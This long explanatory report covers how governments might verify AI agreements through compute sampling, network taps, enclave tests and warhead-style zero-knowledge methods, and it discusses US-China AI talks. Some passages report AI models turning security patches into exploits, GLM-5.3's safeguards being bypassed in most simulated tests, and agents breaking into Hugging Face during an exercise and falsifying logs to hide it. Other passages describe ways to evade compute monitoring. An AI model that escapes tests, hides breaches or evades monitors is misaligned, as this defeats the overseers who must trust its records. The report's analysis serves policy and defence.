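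A software flaw loses its value in a similar way. An attacker who knows of a flaw that the software's maker has not noticed can use it against anyone who runs the program. Once the maker issues a fix, called a patch, the flaw works only against people who have not installed it. If half the remaining users updated each week, about 6 per cent would still be exposed after four weeks. Using a secret flaw can also reveal it, which is why Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes a strategy of making attacks on the Firefox browser so expensive that few people could afford to waste one.

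However, a patch also reveals the flaw it fixes. An attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then strike before users update. This used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic reports that Mythos built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches without human help. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a later, similar test of GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. Using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, the model broke into all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in compute, and the fastest took 12 hours.

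These results have limits. Preparing the experiments cost Ament and colleagues over $100,000, and similar attempts against Chrome failed. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the team reported it. Even so, the results show that a defender who publishes a fix for a flaw may also teach attackers how to exploit it, at least for a few days.

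Software makers can reduce the danger by controlling when they release information about bugs. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Ament and colleagues recommend keeping the fix itself private until it is ready to ship, and delivering it faster. In both cases, the maker shares the information after it has lost most of its value to an attacker.

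### Publishing the score and restricting the tool

In 2026, AI developers controlled when and to whom they released models that were good at hacking. Anthropic announced Mythos in April but gave it only to selected organisations that defend important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that these organisations used Mythos to find more than 10,000 flaws before attackers had anything comparable. The public learned how capable the model was but did not get access to it or to the details of the flaws.

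Z.ai did something similar for a much shorter time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company published GLM-5.3's score of 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known flaws, but delayed the weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI's and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of cyberattacks.

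A competitor learns very little from a test score about how to build the model, but does learn that the result is possible. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos on one test within months. Because access to Mythos was restricted, Z.ai is less likely to have distilled this skill from it, though Z.ai could have learned from less restricted American models. Z.ai said less in Axios about its data than about its training, in which the model practised cyber tasks in controlled environments. That method does not depend on a rival's answers, so restricting Mythos could not have prevented it.

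The restriction gave defenders more time. AISI similarly describes the lag between closed and open models as a period when people with access to the best closed systems can prepare. That period ends once comparable weights are public, because nobody can recall them. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests.

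Z.ai argues that restriction also has drawbacks. Baptista and Chen report that the company wants open-source developers and small security teams to have advanced defensive tools, not just a few closed-model companies. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. The disagreement is partly about how quickly small teams could repair their software if they and their attackers received the same model on the same day.

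### What one month is worth

If a disclosure lets a rival catch up one month sooner, a leader that was four months ahead loses a quarter of its lead, while one that was 24 months ahead loses about 4 per cent. The same inspection could therefore be serious for a company like Anthropic in 2026 but minor for a state with a two-year lead.

A rival's gain can look different when measured in capability rather than time. If the length of task AI models can handle doubles every four months, one extra month of progress lets the rival's models handle tasks about 19 per cent longer, whatever the size of the lead.

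| Lead before the disclosure | Share of the lead lost | Leader's task length compared with the rival's, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 24 months | 4% | 64 times | 54 times |

Whether 1.7 times is much worse than 2 times depends on what the leader needs. If the leader can defend its networks only while its models handle tasks at least 1.8 times as long as the rival's, that one month removes its protection. In the race models described earlier, a small change matters most when a narrow lead decides the outcome.

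A short lead also means that secrets go out of date quickly. If rivals usually catch up within four to seven months, they would probably learn little from the records of a year-old training run, but last week's records could save them much work. A government could make disclosure less risky by waiting, but an inspector who sees the records a year late can no longer stop the run. Old records may still reveal lasting facts, such as the layout of a data centre.

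All of these figures assume that the disclosure saves the rival a month. If the rival would have worked out the same thing a week later, the disclosure saves it only a week, or about 6 per cent of a four-month lead. If the rival lacked the chips to use the method for three months, the disclosure may save it nothing. Epoch AI points out that a company that learned a leader's methods on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model.

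Measurements of the lag between companies cannot show how long rivals would have taken without a disclosure, because researchers see only what happened after it. Researchers could compare how long rivals took to reproduce published methods and secret ones. But developers choose what to publish, and they are more likely to publish a method that others were about to find. Rivals would have reproduced such methods quickly anyway, so the comparison would overstate how much publication helped them.

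## Technical trials of proving compliance while revealing little

When an inspection reveals less, it matters less how quickly a rival could use the information. Physicists have spent decades looking for ways to confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning how it works, and have tested some in laboratories. Engineers now propose similar methods for AI, but most are still designs or small trials.

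### A box that shows only pass or fail

Under a treaty that requires states to dismantle warheads, a state could hand over a dummy and keep the real weapon. An inspector could detect a dummy by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement of a real warhead would reveal what it is made of and how its parts fit together. The X-ray system at Votkinsk could tell two missiles apart by one harmless dimension, but a dummy warhead could imitate any single harmless feature.

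An information barrier is equipment that takes the secret measurement, analyses it automatically and shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as a green light for a genuine warhead and a red light for anything else.

Both sides have to trust the box. A host that built it might hide a switch that turns the light green for any object, and an inspector that built it might make it store the measurements. The two sides could build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose one to use and another to take apart. But the inspector most wants to examine the box that measured the warhead, and the host will not let the inspector take that one home because its memory may still hold secrets. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, conclude that engineers have struggled to build a barrier both sides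 would trust, because electronics are always at risk of tampering and snooping.

Detectors without electronics avoid much of this problem. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* describes one that the inspector makes. She shines a laser into it from many positions and angles and keeps a private list of the light patterns that come out, so that she can later check whether someone has swapped the detector. The host can X-ray the detectors for forbidden materials and break open a random selection.

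### Testing a warhead without recording its secrets

A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else, under stated assumptions. Cryptographers invented such proofs for mathematical claims. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a physical version for warheads. The inspection never produces a secret measurement, so it needs no box to hide one.

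The inspector first needs a reference warhead that she accepts as genuine, for instance because she picked it from a missile on active duty. The host then sends neutrons through this warhead and through each object it claims is identical. Detectors on the far side count the neutrons that get through. Since dense parts block more neutrons, the counts would normally form a picture of the warhead's interior.

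To prevent this, the host secretly gives each detector a starting count, called a preload. Suppose a detector would count about 10,000 neutrons with nothing in the way and about 6,000 behind a genuine warhead. The host preloads it with 4,000, so the inspector sees about 10,000 at the end. A detector behind a denser part might gain only 3,000, so the host preloads it with 7,000. Every detector therefore ends at about 10,000, a result the inspector could have predicted without any test.

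Random variation in such a count is about the square root of the total, or 100 here. If a fake adds 5,500 instead of 6,000, the detector shows 9,500, which is five standard deviations too low. A genuine warhead would give a count that low about once in 3.5 million tests. A better fake that added 5,900 would give a count only one standard deviation too low, which would happen with a genuine warhead about one time in six. The inspector would need about 25 times as many neutrons to detect the better fake with the same confidence.

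The host could try to match the preload to the fake. With a preload of 4,500, the fake's 5,500 brings the total back to 10,000. But the inspector randomly assigns the sets of detectors to the objects, including the reference warhead. If the set preloaded for the fake ends up behind the genuine warhead, it shows 10,500.

Philippe and colleagues calculate the odds that a host could cheat undetected with ten objects, including the reference warhead, and a test that misses one mismatch in ten. A host that presented nine fakes with matching preloads would escape detection 19 per cent of the time. Three independent rounds would reduce that to less than 1 per cent.

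The procedure protects only an honest host, since a failed test reveals something about how the fake differs from the real warhead. Philippe and colleagues think this might help deter cheating. A careless host could also leak information. If it made every preload 2 per cent too strong, a detector preloaded with 4,000 would end at about 10,080, and one preloaded with 1,000 at about 10,020. An inspector who averaged enough tests could begin to see the secret pattern.

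For their 2016 demonstration, Philippe and colleagues used two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in place of warhead parts and covered them with an aluminium hood. They placed seven detectors behind the cubes. Each detector contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so the team could count the bubbles in photographs without electronics inside the detector. They exposed the detectors ten times for each arrangement of cubes and added up the counts, for an expected total of 1,191 bubbles per detector.

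When the arrangement matched the reference, the counts varied randomly around that total, as the theory predicted. The team then tried four fakes. They swapped the cubes from left to right, added a steel cube, removed a steel cube, and replaced a steel cube with an aluminium one. The first three stood out clearly. The last was less certain, since a genuine object would give a result that unusual about 1.3 per cent of the time.

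The method worked on simple objects, but the demonstration used no nuclear material and only one angle and one neutron energy. Random variation was nearly 3 per cent of the total, compared with 1 per cent in the example with 10,000 counts. A real inspection would have to detect subtler changes from several angles.

Verification would also need a trustworthy reference warhead. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes how two states might obtain one. A joint team would arrive at a missile base unannounced, pick a weapon at random and keep it under seal until they took it apart. They would then compare its nuclear core with others through a filter made by the host, whose composition the inspectors did not know. In simulations, *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* found that such a measurement could take less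 than a second, but called for much more research. Five years later, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* said that nobody had yet fully worked out the best procedure.

### Checking a data centre

Fujimoto and Benz are right that AI has no equivalent of a neutron count. But a computation has an advantage over a warhead because anyone with the program and the data can rerun it and compare the results.

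In the earlier example, the operator of a data centre with 10,000 chips, or 7.2 million chip-hours a month, has to rule out an undeclared training run of 1 million chip-hours. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the problem into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that the operator described the declared work accurately, and that no undeclared work took place in this data centre or a hidden one.

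Inspectors begin by counting the chips in a data centre and recording their serial numbers, then use seals or cameras to make sure nobody adds or removes any. They can then work out how much computing the centre could have done.

The operator next has to record what the chips did in a way that it cannot change later. Security features in the chips could keep logs, or separate devices could record the data passing through the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes the second approach for all the cables that connect a cluster with the outside world. Each device computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. If the inspectors later ask for a particular piece, they can check it against its hash to confirm that the operator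 has not changed it.

The design uses simple glass splitters to copy the light signals, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. Another device removes messages that an operator might hide in the timing of signals or the labels on data packets. The designers expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

The inspectors then check a sample. Suppose they divide the month's 7.2 million chip-hours into 7,200 equal blocks. A forbidden run would fill 1,000 of them, so twenty blocks chosen at random would include at least one from the run about 95 per cent of the time. Each side contributes a hidden number to the random choice, so that neither can control which blocks are chosen. The operator must supply the program and data for those twenty blocks, and a secure facility reruns them. The rerun takes 20,000 chip-hours,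 less than 0.3 per cent of the month's total, and 28 chips could complete it in thirty days.

The two sides also have to trust the facility's chips. Scher and Thiergart rely on a single data centre that both sides trust. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) instead proposes that each side bring its own chips and compare the results. The results would differ if the inspector's chip falsely reported a violation or the host's chip concealed one. Guards and physical barriers would have to keep the data inside the facility.

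Re-running a block reveals a false record only if the results differ. An operator might write a program that appears only to answer customers' questions but also trains a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting such programs as an unsolved problem. Chips can also give slightly different results when they rerun the same program, so checkers have to allow small differences without letting an operator use them to hide cheating.

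Finally, the facility gives the inspectors an answer in an agreed form, such as "no discrepancy" or "further checks needed", without showing them the code or the model. The inspectors need to know what to do when further checks are needed. If technical faults cause honest blocks to fail the check 1 per cent of the time, twenty blocks a month would produce two or three false alarms a year in this data centre alone. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that the agreement will collapse if the inspectors treat every fault as a violation, but that a cheat has less to fear if they readily accept technical excuses. It recommends that the two sides agree in advance how an investigation will proceed and how much more the host must reveal at each stage.

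### Ways to look at less of the work

If the armed forces use a fifth of the chips, about four of the twenty blocks will contain military work, and the host has to let that work into the facility. Some proposals are meant to make this unnecessary. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a cap on how fast chips can exchange data. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a finished model can answer questions with far fewer. The host could therefore let the armed forces run finished models on capped chips without showing inspectors the questions. The researchers built a minimal version on AI chips and tested it with legitimate workloads and attempts to get round the cap. A training method that needed less communication could make the cap less effective.

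*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a way to stop the results of a forbidden run from leaving the data centre. Inspectors would pick outputs at random and ask the operator to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have produced nearly the same outputs. The more closely that computation predicts the outputs, the less hidden information they can carry. If a model's weights filled a terabyte and an operator could smuggle out only a gigabyte a day, copying them out would take almost three years. But the operator could still use the model inside the data centre.

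Power meters would reveal less about each job. Inspectors could measure how much energy the declared work should take and compare it with what the centre used. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that no verifier can do this today. The energy needed for each operation depends on the type of chip, its software and its cooling, so a measurement on the inspectors' own machines may not apply to the host's. In the example, an error of 14 per cent would be enough to hide the entire forbidden run.

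A true zero-knowledge proof would let the operator prove that it had run a computation as declared without giving the data to any facility. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes an early system that took 88 seconds to prove one result from an image classifier with 15 million parameters, and notes that such models are orders of magnitude smaller than language models. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) adds that short proofs face limits for some kinds of computation even when privacy is not needed. Cankaya's working paper therefore proposes rerunning the computation, and using zero-knowledge proofs instead only if they become practical.

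### A trial with a commercial model

One part of such a system has now worked with a real company's model. In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit, reported that it had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing the model's weights or showing Google the test questions. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the questions were unused ones from AILuminate, a set of safety tests. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions.

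The test took place in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts the data it is processing so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The hardware first produced an attestation, a signed statement of what code it would run, and both sides approved the code. The encrypted questions and weights then entered the enclave. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers to its test.

The testers wanted to keep their questions secret because a developer that sees them can train its model on them. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), which describes a similar procedure, cites strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. Contracts can forbid developers from training on the questions, but the tester must still trust them to comply.

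The enclave works much like an information barrier and raises the same question of who built it. This one was Google's, and the parties had no reason to think the others would attack it. The United States and China would have to assume that the other side's intelligence agencies might. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features built into chips. Harack and colleagues examine how two states could check each other's hardware and code before using it.

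Some tests require more than asking a model questions. Scher and Thiergart note that a thorough evaluation may require repeated experiments on the weights and further training, which a government would hesitate to let foreigners do. They suggest that the two sides could jointly build an "evaluations bot", a program both trust to do this work.

### How far each method has got

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups its main methods into six layers: features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could eventually verify an agreement on its own. The table includes these and the other methods above.

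| Method | What an inspector learns | What it can miss | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How much the site can compute | Undeclared sites | Feasible with ordinary inspection |
| Security features in chips | A record of what the chips did | Sabotage by whoever made the chips | Some features are common, but not ready for this use |
| Network taps | Amount and timing of traffic | Results that stay in the cluster | Proposed |
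| Re-running samples | Whether the records match the work | Disguised programs and small jobs | Proposed |
| Power meters | When the site is busy | Work smaller than the measurement error | Early research |
| Caps on links between chips | Which chips could train a large model together | Training that needs little communication | Prototype |
| Tests in an enclave | A model's scores | Models the host does not submit | Tried with a commercial model |
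| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know and will say | Secrets kept by a few loyal people | Ready to use, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Whatever the agencies can find | Well-hidden projects | In use, but hard for others to check |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that states will be able to evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement signed soon would have to rely mainly on human sources, including spies, and the host has the least control over what else these sources reveal. For example, a whistleblower who knows about one forbidden run may also know about twenty secret runs that the agreement allows.

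### Limits on research

A limit on large training runs is easier to check than a limit on the research that makes smaller runs more powerful. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) studies how governments could verify a ban on such research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers have proposed an international halt to developing superintelligence.

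Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a common AI chip, to create about half of those methods. Eight chips running for thirty days use 5,760 chip-hours, or 0.08 per cent of the example data centre's capacity. A random sample of twenty blocks would have less than a 2 per cent chance of including any of that work. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small.

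The other half needed more computing power. And many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers trying to improve the best models eventually have to test them at a larger scale, where inspectors are more likely to notice. The number of people to watch is also limited. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills, but AI systems may soon do much of the work, and a state can copy those systems in secret.

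Scher lists 28 possible measures, including some that prevent research instead of detecting it. Many involve examining people and documents because the research leaves few physical traces. Governments could put auditors inside laboratories full time, as the United States has done at its nuclear power plants since 1978, or install monitoring software on researchers' computers. They could also pay whistleblowers, as an American financial regulator has done since 2010, with payments totaling more than $2 billion. Scher suggests governments might also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

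Most of these would expose far more than a count of chips. An auditor who checks a laboratory's research plans for forbidden work also learns which permitted ideas look promising. Scher's closest equivalent to an information barrier is an AI system that reads the code, experiment logs and research documents and reports only possible violations. But inspectors would have to make sure the laboratory showed it everything and nobody had tricked it into overlooking a violation. The system would also need to judge whether an idea was new and important, which is much harder than checking whether a computation gives the same result twice.

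### How small answers add up

Even a one-word answer can reveal something, and repeated answers can reveal much more. Suppose a laboratory started its latest project in one of eight weeks, and a rival does not know which. A random guess is right one time in eight. A yes-or-no answer that rules out four weeks improves the odds to one in four, and the answers to three well-chosen questions identify the week. Researchers can measure leakage by comparing how well someone can guess a secret before and after seeing the answers.

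Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. He gives no figures for how much leaked, and he cautions that the results do not show a whole agreement could protect secrets from a hostile state.

Suppose inspectors are told each week whether the laboratory used more than half its chips for training. Over six months the answer is yes for six weeks, no for seven, yes for six and no for seven. A rival could learn things from this sequence that no single answer reveals. It would probably expect another burst of training the next week. If the laboratory released a model ten weeks after each of the first two bursts, the rival could also estimate when the next model would appear. If the third burst stopped after two weeks, the rival might guess that something had gone wrong.

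A better question would be whether any undeclared run above the limit had taken place. As long as the host complied, the answer would always be no, just as every detector in the warhead test ends at about 10,000. The system would also have to send the answer at a fixed time, because delays whenever the data centre was busy would still reveal its schedule.

Less frequent answers would reveal less but might come too late. With all 10,000 chips, an operator could finish a forbidden run of 1 million chip-hours in 100 hours, or just over four days, and copy the model before the next weekly report. To give a useful warning, the system would have to check the work almost continuously without revealing its pattern to the inspectors.

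### Why better analysis may not help

Daley argues that better technology could make these problems worse, because better analysis can extract more secrets from the same data. A power reading that today shows only whether a data centre is busy might one day reveal what kind of model it is training. A host that fears this hands over less data, and the inspectors then ask for more access. Politicians who distrust the agreement use the inspectors' doubts to demand a higher standard of proof.

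Daley reasons from the history of arms control and does not measure how strong this feedback is. The sampling example gives some idea of when it would matter. The table shows roughly how many of the 7,200 blocks inspectors would have to check under different standards.

| Smallest run they must detect | 95% chance of detection | 99.9% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million chip-hours | 20 blocks | 47 blocks |
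| 100,000 chip-hours | 215 blocks | 494 blocks |

Greater certainty adds fairly little to inspectors' work, whereas looking for smaller runs adds a lot. Critics could demand a search for smaller runs for political reasons, and more efficient algorithms could make one necessary. Under the strictest standard in the table, inspectors would check about a hundred blocks of military work instead of four.

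If the secure facility leaked nothing, the extra blocks would only take more computing time. But suppose each block brought a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious leak. The chance of at least one leak would be 2 per cent a month with 20 blocks and 39 per cent with 494. A host that could accept a small weakness in a modest agreement might therefore find it intolerable in a stricter one.

### Filterability

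Daley proposes designing every monitoring system for filterability, which lets the host check what inspectors learn, as Soviet officials did with the X-ray images at Votkinsk. Daley would also separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, so that the host does not have to rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they do not need. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that new tools could make AI agreements credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets.

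Daley wants a technical body to state what each instrument could reveal and to whom, test how much leaks when someone asks repeatedly or combines the answers with other data, and limit how long anyone could keep the data. In the weekly example, the testers would look at six months of answers alongside satellite pictures and job advertisements, because a real rival would have all of these.

The warhead test comes close to this ideal. The host prepares the preloads and sees the same final counts as the inspector, so it knows what she has learned. For the data centre, the two sides could approve every message before it left the secure facility and destroy the facility's storage afterwards. But the inspector also has secrets. If a spy's report leads her to ask for one particular block, a host that can see all her requests may work out what she suspects and how she found out. Random sampling protects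 both sides, since the host learns nothing from the choice of blocks.

Daley admits that filterability would slow the feedback but not stop it. Some leakage is unavoidable, and whether any system could keep AI secrets from a determined state is still conjecture. Rules for inspectors also cannot control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. In terms of the earlier inspection model, filterability would improve detection while giving the inspecting state little more that it could use in a conflict, but it could not reduce what that state already knew.

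Governments would still have to judge the remaining risk of cheating. Daley proposes tests by independent teams to make it harder for opponents to exaggerate that risk. The teams would agree beforehand on what kinds of cheating to try, disclose who funds them and report how uncertain their results are. They could not publish everything, because a full account of how to evade an inspection would help anyone who wanted to cheat. A panel would have to examine the most sensitive results and release only its conclusions, which neither government would have much reason to believe unless it trusted the panel.

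## What the United States and China have agreed to tell each other about AI

In 2026 the United States and China began working out what to tell each other about AI. They promised to discuss its risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, and the US Treasury Secretary has since said they also agreed to keep people in charge of major military operations. None of this requires the inspections or instruments described in the previous section. The talks are therefore evidence of what the two rivals will disclose when neither can check much of what the other says.

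### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and focused on managing AI's risks. Beijing saw the talks more as a way to steady the overall relationship. It also used them to object to American restrictions on Chinese AI, according to 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, a Bulgarian newspaper report that cites Chinese state radio.

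In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

In May 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, he and Xi agreed that their governments would start a dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one.

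Officials prepared the details in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. They discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating a channel for such warnings. By the end of the visit, the two presidents had agreed to both the AI dialogue and the channel.

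On 10 November, Bessent added that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them subject to human judgement, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human control of major military actions. It is unclear whether officials also held the round of the dialogue both governments had promised for November. The presidents could next meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump expects Xi to attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

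### One agreement in two texts

The two governments published their accounts of the September summit within a day of each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the lines on AI from both accounts, and they are almost identical. The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ much more.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | "Super intelligence" | Artificial intelligence |
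| Dialogue | On risks and benefits | On risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A bilateral communication channel |
| Human control (Shenzhen) | People involved in any military decision AI makes; no autonomy for major military actions | AI always under human control |

The first difference is over terminology and is mostly a matter of taste. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House announced that both countries had agreed to use his preferred term. Beijing kept its own term, and a spokesperson said only that China respected the American wording, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*.

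Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, whereas researchers such as Katzke and Futerman use it only for systems far more capable than people. If negotiators later wrote the narrower meaning into the channel's rules, the channel would cover hardly any of the incidents so far.

The difference over human control matters more. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, in a sentence that did not mention armed forces. Bessent described a military agreement, and his wording contains two standards. One requires people to take part in any military decision, and the other covers major military actions. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break the first standard but probably not the second.

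No written statement from the talks includes the agreement Bessent described, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That agreement is broader than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also weaker. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* notes that the White House put the 2024 understanding in a statement and that an official Chinese summary echoed it.

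### What an incident alert would give away

Neither government has said which incidents it would report or what it would say about them. Suppose an American company's AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, escapes from a test and starts altering files at a Chinese hospital. An alert might contain some of the following.

| Content of the alert | Use to the hospital | What else Beijing learns |
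|---|---|---|
| When the attack began | Finding undamaged backups | How long the company took to notice |
| Internet addresses the agent is using | Blocking it | Perhaps which data centre it runs in |
| The software flaw it exploited | Repairing the software | That the model can exploit flaws of this kind |
| How it escaped from the test | Very little | A weakness in the company's controls |

Washington could leave out the last item, which would be the most damaging to disclose and which the hospital needs least. The addresses might already be in the hospital's own records. By sending only the first three items, Washington would mainly be admitting a failure, which is embarrassing but gives Beijing little help in copying the model.

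Convincing Beijing that the attack was an accident would be harder. A Chinese scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina warns that governments could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. But a government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to claim it was a malfunction. To be believed, Washington might have to hand over the agent's instructions and a log of its actions, which would reveal far more about how the company builds and tests its systems.

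A prompt alert could partly replace this evidence. An attacker seldom warns the victim while the attack can still be stopped, so an alert is more convincing if it arrives before the hospital has noticed anything. But Beijing also learns the most from an early alert, because it cannot yet have discovered the facts for itself.

Complaining about an intrusion can also reveal the victim's secrets. If China complained that an American agent was inside a government network, it would reveal that its defenders could detect the agent there. American officials faced the same problem when they complained about encrypted Soviet missile signals.

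How much the two countries reveal through the channel will depend on the threshold for using it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the American broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

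Chan's threshold would produce fewer alerts than Triolo's and expose less. The frequent alerts under Triolo's could gradually reveal a laboratory's schedule, as weekly answers to inspectors could. But a high threshold would exclude the minor break-ins that might warn both countries of a worse one.

Triolo also points out that each government would first need its own rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without them, Washington could not tell Beijing about an incident that an American laboratory had not disclosed. He thinks the channel would probably also need dedicated technical staff. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants news of any incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons to reach both leaders quickly.

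Some of what an alert would reveal is already public. VOA cites reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the breach by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. Beijing can read about both cases, so Washington would lose little by reporting them formally. Reporting failures inside armed forces or intelligence agencies would give away more, because those institutions have no reason to publish them.

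### What each side would learn from the other's tests

Exchanging testing practices, as Bessent proposed, could reveal more than an alert would, because the exchange would cover methods as well as events. Even a list of the dangers a government tests for would show its priorities and give clues about what its testers miss.

The methods testers use to draw out a model's abilities are more sensitive. A model that fails a task when asked once may succeed if testers give it a specialised tool, divide the task into steps or let it try fifty times. Without these methods, testers will underestimate the danger, but an attacker could use them too. American developers that already accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models are unlikely to welcome an exchange at this level of detail.

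The two sides could still discuss their general procedures under the test for sharing safety knowledge proposed earlier. The Chinese scholar in aisafetychina lists technical exchanges on safety evaluation as one of the narrow subjects suitable for cooperation. She also suggests joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. In an exercise, officials could practise responding to an invented incident and learn what information they would need from each other, without revealing a real model.

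China would learn more from American test results than the United States would learn from Chinese results on open-weight models. American testers can already download those models and examine them without permission, while Chinese testers cannot do the same with closed American models. American officials might still want to know what Chinese companies do when a model fails a test, which they cannot find out by downloading it.

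Bessent's remarks are good evidence that the Treasury considers the subject safe to discuss, but not that either government has shown the other a test, because he was describing what he expected to exchange.

### A promise nobody can check

A government can pledge human control without saying which AI systems its forces use, what they can do or where they are. This makes the pledge easy to give but limits how much it can reassure a rival.

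To verify it, inspectors would have to see how orders pass through military headquarters and read the software that helps officers make decisions. Few kinds of access would be more useful to an enemy. Even full access might not show whether people control the attacks. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour has 18 seconds for each, so a human is involved in every attack but may be doing little more than pressing a button.

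Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. He said commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on AI recommendations unless clear limits reserve some decisions for people. The Shenzhen understanding does not yet set such limits. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

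The agreement could still have some effect within each country, because an officer who wanted to keep a person in the chain of command could cite what the president had agreed to. This is more likely in China, where state media published Xi's sentence, than in the United States, where the agreement rests on a television interview. But Xi's sentence is vaguer than the American statement.

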